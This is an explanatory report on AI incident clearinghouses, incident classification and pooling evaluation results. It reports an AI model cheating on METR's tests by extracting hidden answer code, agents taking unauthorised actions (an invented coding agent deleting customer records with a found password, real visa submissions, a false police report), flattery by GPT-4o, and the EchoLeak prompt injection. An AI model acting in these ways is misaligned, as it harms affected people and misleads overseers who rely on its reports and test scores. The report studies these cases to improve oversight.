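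A month after the launch, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists what they expected of Gold Eagle, and most were sceptical. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for it, because private projects were already doing the work and Congress had given the government's role to CISA. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the security firm Chainguard had each started coordination projects within a few months. Stamos instead wanted the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with industry.

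Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has long worked on flaw disclosure, doubted that the clearinghouse could prevent duplicate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to suppliers. She thought it more realistic to stop federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said the need for validation was "probably a bit outdated", since organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from ones an AI had made up.

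CISA partly addresses this in its published account, where it says Gold Eagle will supplement private efforts, not replace them. CISA thereby concedes that most reports will go elsewhere. That is a reasonable role, and Moussouris herself said that a body that validated reports, merged duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would provide "real value" if it did the work well.

Her doubts about staffing are harder to answer. She said the Carnegie Mellon team behind VINCE could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyse and rank reports before they reached its staff. In October, Gazlay said the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system sorting the submissions. That would be several times the number of flaws expected in the public catalogue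 this year. Sorting software can shorten the queue, but someone still has to pursue suppliers who don't reply. Moussouris had warned in July that a clearinghouse without this capacity would be unable to process the reports it took in.

The specialists also worried about trust and secrecy. Moussouris said the Treasury had neither the job of coordinating disclosure nor the relationships with researchers that CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team had built over decades. A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for hackers. In November, intruders got into some Treasury systems, and the department took parts of its financial crimes bureau offline, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*. That account does not connect the breach to Gold Eagle, but companies will know about it when they decide whether to hand over unpatched flaws.

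Moussouris also asked the government to record a baseline so that people could later tell whether the clearinghouse had helped. By early December 2026, officials appear to have published neither a baseline nor any count of reports handled or flaws fixed, so outsiders can assess Gold Eagle's design but not yet its performance. Gazlay's figure of hundreds of thousands is a planning number.

### Legal protection for companies that share

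A company that tells the government about a flaw may worry that someone will sue it over the disclosure, or that regulators will use the report against it. Sharing with rivals can also raise antitrust questions. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses these worries for cyber threat information and defensive measures. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the Act's protections, which cover liability, antitrust, confidentiality, and regulatory enforcement. The state AI laws lack this kind of safe harbour.

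An official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act were not renewed. Even while the Act is in force, it does not automatically cover what companies do through Gold Eagle, so Wiley advises them to check whether their activities qualify and to look for contractual protection if they may not. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that Gold Eagle will need its own safe harbours, comparable to the Act's and written into law (FDD, 2026).

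A stopgap funding law kept the protections in force after September 30, 2026, by extending them to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. No further extension had been reported by early December. The protections had lapsed before, when the Act's original term ended in autumn 2025 and the government shut down. Bureaucracy Times, a small blog, counts two lapses in all in *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

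A defence bill that the House has passed would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any long renewal. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from threatening social media companies into restricting speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He objects that friendly contact between government and industry can turn into threats, which is also the main worry about an AI clearinghouse.

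The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That would be a particular problem for Gold Eagle, which needs new participants.

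### The list that binds only federal agencies

CISA also keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have already used. A directive requires federal civilian agencies to fix these flaws. For everyone else the catalogue is advisory, though CISA "strongly urges" all organisations to use it.

Most organisations are slow to fix such flaws. GitLab, which sells tools for this work, cites figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. The median time to fully patch a known exploited flaw was 43 days, up from 32, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws. Attackers can often exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure.

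These figures show that most of the repair work is still undone weeks after an urgent, well-supported warning is published. A lack of staff may explain much of this, as may the difficulty of finding which systems contain the faulty component. The figures don't measure the catalogue's effect, because they don't compare listed flaws with similar unlisted ones, and GitLab's summary doesn't separate private firms from agencies under orders. Private firms might be even slower without the list.

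### What carries over to AI incidents

An AI incident clearinghouse could adopt Gold Eagle's early steps with few changes, including contacting the developer privately before publication. It could also rank failures in a similar way, by whether they have happened outside a test, how much harm they could do, and whether they could recur without a person's help.

The legal protections would carry over less well. The 2015 Act covers cyber threats and might not cover a report that a model had deceived its overseers. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would add new ones, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

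Software flaws and model misbehaviour differ most in how a repair is checked. Once the image library is patched, an engineer can test it with the file that broke the old version. A model, however, may respond differently each time it gets the same prompt. If it misbehaves in 1% of runs, a tester who runs the prompt 100 times has about a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A tester needs roughly 300 clean runs in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and that result holds only for one prompt in one setting. Further training may lower the rate without removing the behaviour.

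This also affects the start of the process. Gazlay said that before telling anybody to act, "I need to see proof". For a software flaw, one working attack can be enough. A log of an AI incident can prove that the model did something once, but not how often it will do it again or whether another company's model would do the same.

Some AI incidents have ordinary engineering fixes. After the visa case, a company could block its test machines from live websites and confirm within minutes that the block works, although the model would be just as likely as before to continue with a real form if it found one. Fixes to a model can also reach users faster than software patches. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every customer at once, while the hospitals in the earlier example must each install the new library. However, the developer cannot update copies of a model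 that people have downloaded.

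## How do separate incident reports become warnings that others can use?

A clearinghouse has to check reports, merge duplicates, code each case by cause and harm, search the cases for patterns, and decide whether to send an alert. Software can do much of the sorting, but someone still has to make a judgement at every step, and a poor judgement early on can distort the final warning.

In an invented case, a company asks its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to repair a failing program. The agent finds an employee's password for the live customer database in an old file, logs in with it and deletes 2,000 records. The company sends a report to a clearinghouse, a customer sends another, and a trade journalist writes a story. Engineers elsewhere would want to know whether coding agents often misuse credentials (passwords and access keys) they find, and how to prevent it.

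### What the form asks

People who design an intake form have to decide how the answers will be used. Investigators can use a short form to decide where to look, but if nobody will investigate, the form has to collect enough detail to explain the cause. Sidhu and colleagues compared templates from the European Commission, the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They attributed many of the differences to a lack of agreement about what incident reports should do.

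| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system was involved? | EU database number, serial or batch number, software versions | How people were using it, how independently it acted, whether several systems interacted | Technical documentation, such as model cards and datasheets |
| What caused the incident? | Two open questions at first, with the root cause left to the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor; categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | Detailed categories from the start |
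| Whom did it harm? | Mainly users | Many groups, including children, trade unions and businesses | Affected people and organisations |
| How bad was it? | Type and severity of harm | Type and severity of harm | Also whether the harm can be remedied and how often it occurs |

The Commission's two open-ended questions are "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" A busy employee could answer both with "the agent used the wrong password", and the clearinghouse would have to call back for details. The OECD template would probably get more from the same employee because it includes questions about how independently the agent was working and which other systems it touched. It is therefore the best of the three for incidents involving agents. Its weakness is that it also has a field for the category of cause, and someone who doesn't know the cause yet may pick one anyway.

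Even dates can be ambiguous. The Commission asks when an incident started and ended but does not formally define either. The database incident could end when the company blocks the agent, or a week later when it restores the records. Sidhu and colleagues suggest letting reporters mark a date as known, estimated or unknown.

A form must also work for people outside the company that built the system. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

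### The records behind a report

Whoever checks an incident report must decide how much evidence to require before treating it as true. When an AI agent is involved, most of the evidence is in records that outsiders cannot see. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident to work out which records an investigator needs. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, and contextual factors come from its task, tools and surroundings. Cognitive errors are visible lapses in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, and the term does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

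All three could apply to the deleted records. The developer may have trained the agent to finish tasks at almost any cost. Somebody left a password in a file the agent could read. The agent may also have missed signs that the password was not meant for it. These explanations call for different repairs, so Ezell and colleagues ask for records that would help tell them apart:

| Records | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
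|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts without personal or sensitive information | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning, with times and anonymised user numbers |
| The AI system | Exact version, links to public documentation, harmless settings | Training methods and data, test results, and a log of changes to each version |
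| Tools the agent used | Name, version, what the tool lets an agent do, and what access it requires | What the agent did with the tool, how it gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

In severe cases, Ezell and colleagues also want developers to give investigators secure access to the model so that the investigators can try to recreate the incident.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a since-fixed flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, to show what happens without such records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

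A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat or a false assumption, but it does not always match how the model reached its answer. Logs from the system the agent acted on are often better evidence. In the invented case, the customer database would have its own record of which password someone used, when, and from which machine.

Logs also have to be kept until somebody needs them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing by default. A false murder report that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga.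 The 30-day rule may not have covered that case, which came from the company's own testing. But if a customer's incident went undetected for as long, the log could be deleted before anyone looked for it.

### One incident or many

If the company, the customer and the journalist all give the company's name and the date, it is easy to tell that their reports describe the same deleted records. If the customer knows only that an account has vanished, someone has to decide whether the reports are similar enough to merge.

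Repeated failures are harder to count. Anthropic's model submitted 20 visa applications in two separate months, which could be one incident, two or 20. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and an analyst could count one faulty update or an enormous number of flattering answers. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. A clearinghouse could reasonably keep both numbers, because engineers need to count causes to make repairs and officials need to count events to measure harm. Totals mean little unless the clearinghouse states how it counts. The Mitiga executive writes that four leading AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, but puts his own tally at probably over 80.

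The number of reports about an incident is also a poor guide to its importance. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found between one and 58 reports per incident in the AI Incident Database. To explain the variation, one prolific contributor said they stopped searching for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

### Coding by cause and harm

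Staff give each incident standard labels so that they can find similar cases among thousands. Some labelling schemes cover why an incident happened. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, for example, records what an AI system was for, which technology it used and what technical fault caused the problem, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". Other schemes cover the harm. CSET's separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has one scheme for causes and another that sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One incident can have labels from several schemes, because each covers different aspects of it.

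Labels can hide differences in what caused an incident. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes involving the same model of self-driving car. In one, another vehicle braked unexpectedly, and in the other, the car misread a stop sign. Someone classifying the crashes with little information could label both as collisions that injured people, although engineers would have to fix a different problem in each case.

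The choice of label can also depend on a fact missing from the report. In October 2026, NIST and two other federal agencies published voluntary advice on incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the definition covers only significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, and an attacker's hidden instructions count as instructions. The deletion would therefore be a control incident if the coding agent used the stray password on its own initiative, but not if the old file contained an attacker's hidden command to use it. Someone labeling the report without the log would have to guess which happened.

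Classification schemes also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if categories were based on the AI methods in use before about 2017, when the design behind today's language models appeared, most incidents would now fall under "other". New categories would fix this but make it harder to compare this year's figures with older ones.

### Hiding who was involved

De-identification works well when many people could have sent a report. An account of a mistake by an unnamed airline pilot could be about any of thousands of people. There are so few frontier developers that single notices are hard to anonymise, as is California's yearly summary. If a notice concerned one of the four companies in the Mitiga executive's count, a reader with no other information would have a one in four chance of guessing which. The month of the incident, the type of test or the name of an outside testing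 partner could then identify the company.

Those details are often the useful ones. In the visa case, an editor could safely remove the State Department, the dates and the number of applications. The editor would still have to explain that the practice page failed and the test machine had access to the live internet, and a rival who knew how Anthropic ran its tests might recognise the case. Waiting until a second company reports something similar helps only a little. If the editor writes that two of the four companies saw the same failure, each of those two knows the other is one of three rivals.

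A notice can conceal the identity of a business that uses an AI system more easily than that of the system's developer. Thousands of companies use coding agents, so a notice that named the agent would reveal its developer but could still conceal which company's customer records the agent deleted, as long as no journalist had published the story.

Users need protection too, because logs can contain their names, messages and files. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has replaced names with codes. Clearinghouse staff therefore have to decide how much of the original log to circulate, if any.

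### A ratio from drug safety

Suppose the clearinghouse now has 4,000 coded cases, and an analyst wants to know whether misuse of credentials is a particular problem with coding agents. Drug regulators face a similar question when doctors and patients report side effects, because many side effects go unreported. One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often a problem appears in reports about one product with how often it appears in reports about all the others:

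ratio = (a ÷ A) ÷ (b ÷ B)

*a* is the number of reports about the product that mention the problem, and *A* is the total number of reports about that product. *b* and *B* are the same two counts for all other products.

If 20 of 400 reports on coding agents mention misuse of credentials, compared with 36 of 3,600 reports on other systems, the shares are 5% and 1%, a ratio of 5. Drug-safety analysts commonly look closer when the ratio is at least 2 and there are at least three reports, and this case meets both conditions. They would then read the reports, because a high ratio does not show that the product caused the problem.

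If half of the 36 incidents with other systems go unreported, the second share falls to 18 of 3,582, or about 0.5%, and the ratio rises to about 10. The missing reports account for the whole increase, and coding agents are no more dangerous than before.

Labeling choices can change the ratio just as easily. If staff label 10 of the 20 coding-agent reports "excessive permissions" instead of "misuse of credentials", the ratio drops from 5 to 2.5. Before anyone acts on the ratio, an analyst has to judge whether different groups report at different rates and whether staff used the labels consistently.

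### Why counts need a measure of use

The ratio is useful because it can be calculated without knowing how much people use each system, but this also means it cannot show how risky a system is. The number of reports a clearinghouse receives about a system equals the number of uses, times the failure rate per use, times the share of failures that people report. If coding agents perform one million tasks and cause 10 reported incidents in the first year, then perform three million tasks and cause 20 in the second, the count doubles. But the rate falls by a third, from 10 per million tasks to about 6.7, provided people report the same share of failures in both years.

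*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how badly news-based counts can mislead. Its co-authors include Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database. The paper used self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and to disclose the miles driven. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month.

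The monthly ups and downs hardly matched either. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. Allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.199. The researchers also used each series to sort months into phases of risk. The two agreed on 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

Abraham and colleagues used the mileage figures for December 2020 to November 2024 and found that the number of incidents was flat while the number per million miles fell. They conclude that more driving, not worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in safety.

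AI agents have no measure comparable to mileage. Developers that run their own models could count tasks, hours or users, but somebody would have to choose the unit and persuade them to share the numbers. Government departments would be an easier place to start. NIST's *AI Incident Database*, a set of slides from the agency's May workshop, points out that they use many AI systems themselves and so have their own interest in collecting reports of failures. A department could count both the incidents and the tasks.

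### Phases instead of rates

Abraham and colleagues propose that, where nobody can calculate a rate, experts should declare which phase a type of incident has reached, as health officials did with unreliable case counts during the COVID-19 pandemic. The six phases are:

1. no evidence that it has occurred
2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion without effective controls
4. established without effective controls
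5. established but controlled
6. rare and controlled

Each phase suggests a different response, from closer monitoring to compulsory reporting or audits.

The self-driving results show why the researchers want people rather than software to declare the phase. They used their knowledge of the industry to identify three events in the news-based data: the arrival of Waymo's cars in California, the start of its competitor Cruise's expansion, and Cruise's withdrawal. Their reading is plausible, but they already had the official collision data, so this did not test what experts could do without it.

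They also tried the method on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. No official record of deepfake use exists, so they estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked popular deepfake tools on the software-sharing site GitHub. After they adjusted for that figure and for media attention, incidents appeared to rise to a lasting higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The finding held when they changed their model's settings. It could still be wrong, because bookmarks do not measure how many deepfakes people make and there is no independent record to check it against.

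### When to send an alert

One well-documented report may be enough to justify a warning if it explains how a failure happened and other companies can easily check for it. The visa case meets both conditions. When the only evidence is a ratio, the clearinghouse should read the underlying cases before issuing a warning, because a false alarm would waste every recipient's time and make the next alert less credible.

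The sender of an alert about credentials might tell engineers that coding agents have used passwords found in files, and suggest checking login records for agents using passwords they weren't issued. The sender also has to decide who receives the alert. About half of the cases in the Mitiga executive's count reached an outside party, such as Hugging Face or the Australian health portal, and he says none of the affected organisations was training or testing an AI agent at the time. An alert sent only to developers would therefore miss others who might be affected next.

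Wording matters because readers can mistake a tentative finding for an established one. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that said "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later The Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds", presenting an informal post as a study. A clearinghouse with a government seal would have to be even more careful, and could state in each warning the number of cases, how well it had checked them and what it did not know.

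Alerts also affect later data. If an alert about credentials prompts people to send in 20 more old cases involving coding agents, the ratio in the example rises from 5 to about 9.5. An analyst who forgot about the alert might conclude that the problem was getting worse and issue another alert.

### What the public databases cover

Three public collections already gather reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) both draw mostly on news stories and accept submissions from the public. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by tracking reputable news outlets, and as of 2024 it did not accept open submissions. News stories seldom contain the logs and version numbers an engineer would need.

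*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that in May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents and the AIAAIC held 905. Four named people had submitted almost half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and its most common sources were American and British news outlets. In the AIAAIC, 47% of the entries concerned the United States alone and 2.3% concerned India. These figures may reflect where English-speaking contributors look more than where AI fails.

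The two collections are also hard to combine. Agarwal and Nene found only six data fields that both used, including the date, the developer and the organisation using the system. The AIAAIC recorded countries and sectors, which the AI Incident Database did not, but lacked the database's detailed information on who was harmed. The AIAAIC also included controversies that would not count as incidents under the OECD's definition, such as scientific journals publishing papers with introductions written by AI.

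Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database hosted several labelling schemes but had not applied any of them to every entry. Abraham and colleagues have since used a language model to label all 1,200 incidents in the database as of October 2025, although a model cannot supply facts that the original news stories left out.

### Whether the databases changed anything

The best evidence on what happens after an incident enters a database comes from Richards and colleagues, who studied all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. They classified every incident by who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. They then read the reports on the 48 incidents with at least one report tagged as a response, and finally compared similar incidents with and without such a report.

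Since 2023 the database's editors have used a tag for official responses from the companies responsible, hoping to collect the technical detail that news stories lack. Only five of the 163 tagged reports met the editors' own written definition. The rest were mostly reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or comments that a company had given to a journalist. This mismatch is the clearest evidence of inconsistent coding in the database.

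Even the five real responses offered little to learn from. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a report by the maker of a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn and improve, but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

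Incidents were more likely to have a tagged response when nobody knew who had built or used the system. These incidents made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response. Most of them involved deepfakes, and the people who responded had nobody to hold responsible. Incidents in which the same organisation had built and used the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a response.

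One such case did lead to political action. Students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of more than 30 girls, according to one of the victims. She and her mother lobbied lawmakers, the state promised new legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill to criminalise sharing such images. But the pressure came from the families and the press, and the database recorded the case afterwards.

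Richards and colleagues conclude that the database is more useful for studying how society reacts to AI failures than for helping engineers prevent them. Their sample of responses is small and depends on what the press covered, but none of these studies identifies a developer that changed a system because of a database entry. Better records might help. Richards and colleagues contrast most of the database with the first self-driving car crash to kill a pedestrian, on which official investigators published detailed reports. The researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk from the public evidence about that crash.

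### What NIST plans to standardise

On May 14, 2026, NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to manage AI incidents. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Turri proposed a compulsory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could check and investigate, with a de-identified channel for engineers and whistleblowers. Turri also suggested linking incident reports to public registers of AI systems, so that investigators could trace a system's history. A register would show which systems exist, but someone would still have to measure how much people use them.

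NIST published its report on the workshop in November. Participants wanted common formats for reports and better ways to preserve evidence, according to ExecutiveGov. They warned that incidents can be hard to reproduce and that the necessary records may belong to a cloud provider or reseller. They proposed contracts that give customers the right to be told about incidents and to obtain evidence. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

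The agency plans to update its guidance on incident response and logging and to examine what AI incident reports should contain, but it has set no deadlines. One part of the new guidance would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. The agency may add a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk. That part would probably cover the case of the coding agent that used a password it found to delete 2,000 customer records.

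## How can a public body pool evaluation results that were obtained in different ways?

Two laboratories can run the same test on the same AI model and get different scores, because a score also depends on how the laboratory set up the test. A public body combining evaluation reports therefore needs to know how each tester ran its tests. Even then, it can often combine the testers' conclusions but seldom their percentage scores.

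### What an evaluation report has to contain

Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into 20% of a set of practice networks, and a government tester reports 89% for the same model and networks. Both could be right. The developer may have allowed one attempt per network, while the tester allowed ten and counted a network as broken if any attempt succeeded. With a 20% chance of success each time, the tester's score would be:

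1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

This assumes that the networks are equally hard and that no attempt affects the next. A clearinghouse that averaged the two scores would publish about 55%, which describes neither test. To avoid such mistakes, it needs at least six items from every tester:

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and whether it is the one on sale | A developer may change a model between the test and its release |
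| Safeguards | On, reduced or off | With safeguards off, a test measures what the model can do. With them on, it measures what a user could get it to do |
| Tools | Each tool, the software that connects it to the model, and the instructions | A model with a command line can do things that a chatbot cannot |
| Attempts | The number per task, and whether one success is enough | The same model can score 20% or 89% |
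| Compute budget | The limit on time, steps or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and how many runs reached it | A low limit can hide an ability |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, who judged it, and what happened to cheating, unfinished or faulty runs | Each choice can change the score |

In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Seah, Zheng and colleagues report how an international network of government AI testers measured the effect of some of these settings. Testers from the UK, Australia and the European Commission gave two openly released models, E and F, two sets of hacking exercises and varied one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect on the success rate, but the choice of exercises had a large effect. With one standard set-up, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on the easier set and 10.5% on the harder one. A report that a model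 "solved 40% of hacking tasks" therefore means little unless it names the tasks.

Results also varied between attempts. On the easier set, Model E solved 39 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, so testing each task once would have given a partly random result. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, even though Model E had often run out of tokens on the harder tasks.

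When the testers removed a tool for running Python programs, the models found other ways to run them. These workarounds used many more tokens, with Model F's use on the easier set rising about 120-fold. Removing the tool might have mattered much more under a tight token limit, so a clearinghouse cannot judge each test setting separately.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

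The report also contains a mistake that a clearinghouse could easily copy. In its detailed analysis, higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced Model E's success and hardly affected Model F's, but its list of key findings swaps the two models. A clearinghouse should therefore ask for the data behind a report as well as the text.

The network first published these results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), so newer models may respond differently. Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could hide more of a stronger model's ability.

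### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes successfully 50% of the time, with length measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that it does not measure how long the model can keep running. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

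GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. In one it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and elsewhere it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

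An invented example shows why the scoring rule can matter so much. Out of 20 tasks that would each take a person 30 hours, a model solves six without cheating, cheats on six and fails eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester drops those six tasks, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rule puts the success rate above 50%, and so the model's horizon above 30 hours. Few tasks are this long, so a few decisions about how to score cheating can change the overall estimate.

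The choice of rule also changes how the model compares with its rivals. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it could do nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared.

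### One figure, all three or none

If a clearinghouse published only the 11.3-hour figure, it would be following METR's usual method, but cheating would lower a model's official score. A developer that wanted to advertise a capable model would then have a reason to train it to stop cheating, or to cheat in ways that testers miss, while one that wanted to stay below an official danger threshold would have a reason to leave the cheating uncorrected.

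Publishing only the highest figure would reward developers for models that exploit faults in tests. It has some merit in security testing, because a real attacker doesn't follow the rules of the task, and finding hidden source code takes skill. But nobody knows whether a model that exploits a faulty test could do 270 hours of work without cheating. The middle figure leaves METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and a developer could raise it by having a model cheat on the tasks it would otherwise fail.

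METR's own doubts are a good reason to publish nothing. But readers would then not learn that METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard software. A company about to give the model access to its code would want to know that. Withholding unreliable scores would also let a developer avoid an official score by releasing a model that breaks the test.

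The best choice is to publish all three figures with their intervals and scoring rules, and to report the cheating rate separately. METR's post gives the three figures but not the cheating rate. A developer could still quote 270 hours in an advertisement and 11.3 hours in a safety document, but a customer could look up the other figures.

A public body would need to word even the cheating rate carefully. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats. A ranking by cheating rate would therefore give developers a reason to reduce detected cheating, which is easier than stopping the cheating itself.

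METR's post shows why a clearinghouse should record a seventh item, the name of anyone who could block the report. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post. METR understood that they were checking for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. If developers can block unfavourable reports, a public collection could be too reassuring even if every report in it is accurate.

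### The same tasks in Singapore and South Korea

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea checked more directly whether two testers would get the same results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 everyday tasks, six designed by each institute, in which an AI agent might leak private information without anyone attacking it. In one task, the agent arranges a meeting with an outside firm and emails a summary of the previous meeting. The agent's notes mention that its company may sue the firm. The agent should remind its colleagues about the possible lawsuit without revealing it to anyone else.

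Both institutes tested the same three unnamed models and ran each task ten times per model. They used the same yes-or-no criteria for whether the agent had done the task correctly and handled the data safely. A fourth model simulated the user and judged the results.

Singapore and Korea built their testing software separately. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, which are different units. Some of Korea's tools were live services, while Singapore used imitations or local copies. Korea's agents had to call a tool to ask the user a question, whereas Singapore's software passed messages between the agent and the user.

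The table gives the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety:

| Tasks designed by | Model | Tested by Singapore | Tested by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs are within five percentage points. The sixth, Model B on Singapore's tasks, differs by 23 points. If all the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large in about one of every 100 comparisons. Finding one among six comparisons is less surprising, but a clearinghouse could not safely ignore it.

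The institutes got almost the same safety results for Model B on those tasks. It was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's, so an official who asked whether the model leaked data would have got the same answer from both. Their results on whether it had done the work differed more. It was fully correct in 35 of Singapore's runs but only 21 of Korea's.

Some of the smaller gaps came from the treatment of unfinished runs. Singapore excluded 17 runs on Korea's tasks because they reached its step limit. For Model A, that left 12 successes in 56 runs, or 21.4%. If Singapore had counted Model A's four excluded runs as failures, the score would have been 12 out of 60, or 20.0%, the same as Korea's.

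Baek and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the 23-point gap, because they deliberately let several parts of the set-up differ at once. The judge may have contributed, since one wrong judgement is enough to fail a whole run. For Model B on Singapore's tasks, human reviewers disagreed with the judge on two of the 61 criteria they checked from Korea's runs and on none from Singapore's.

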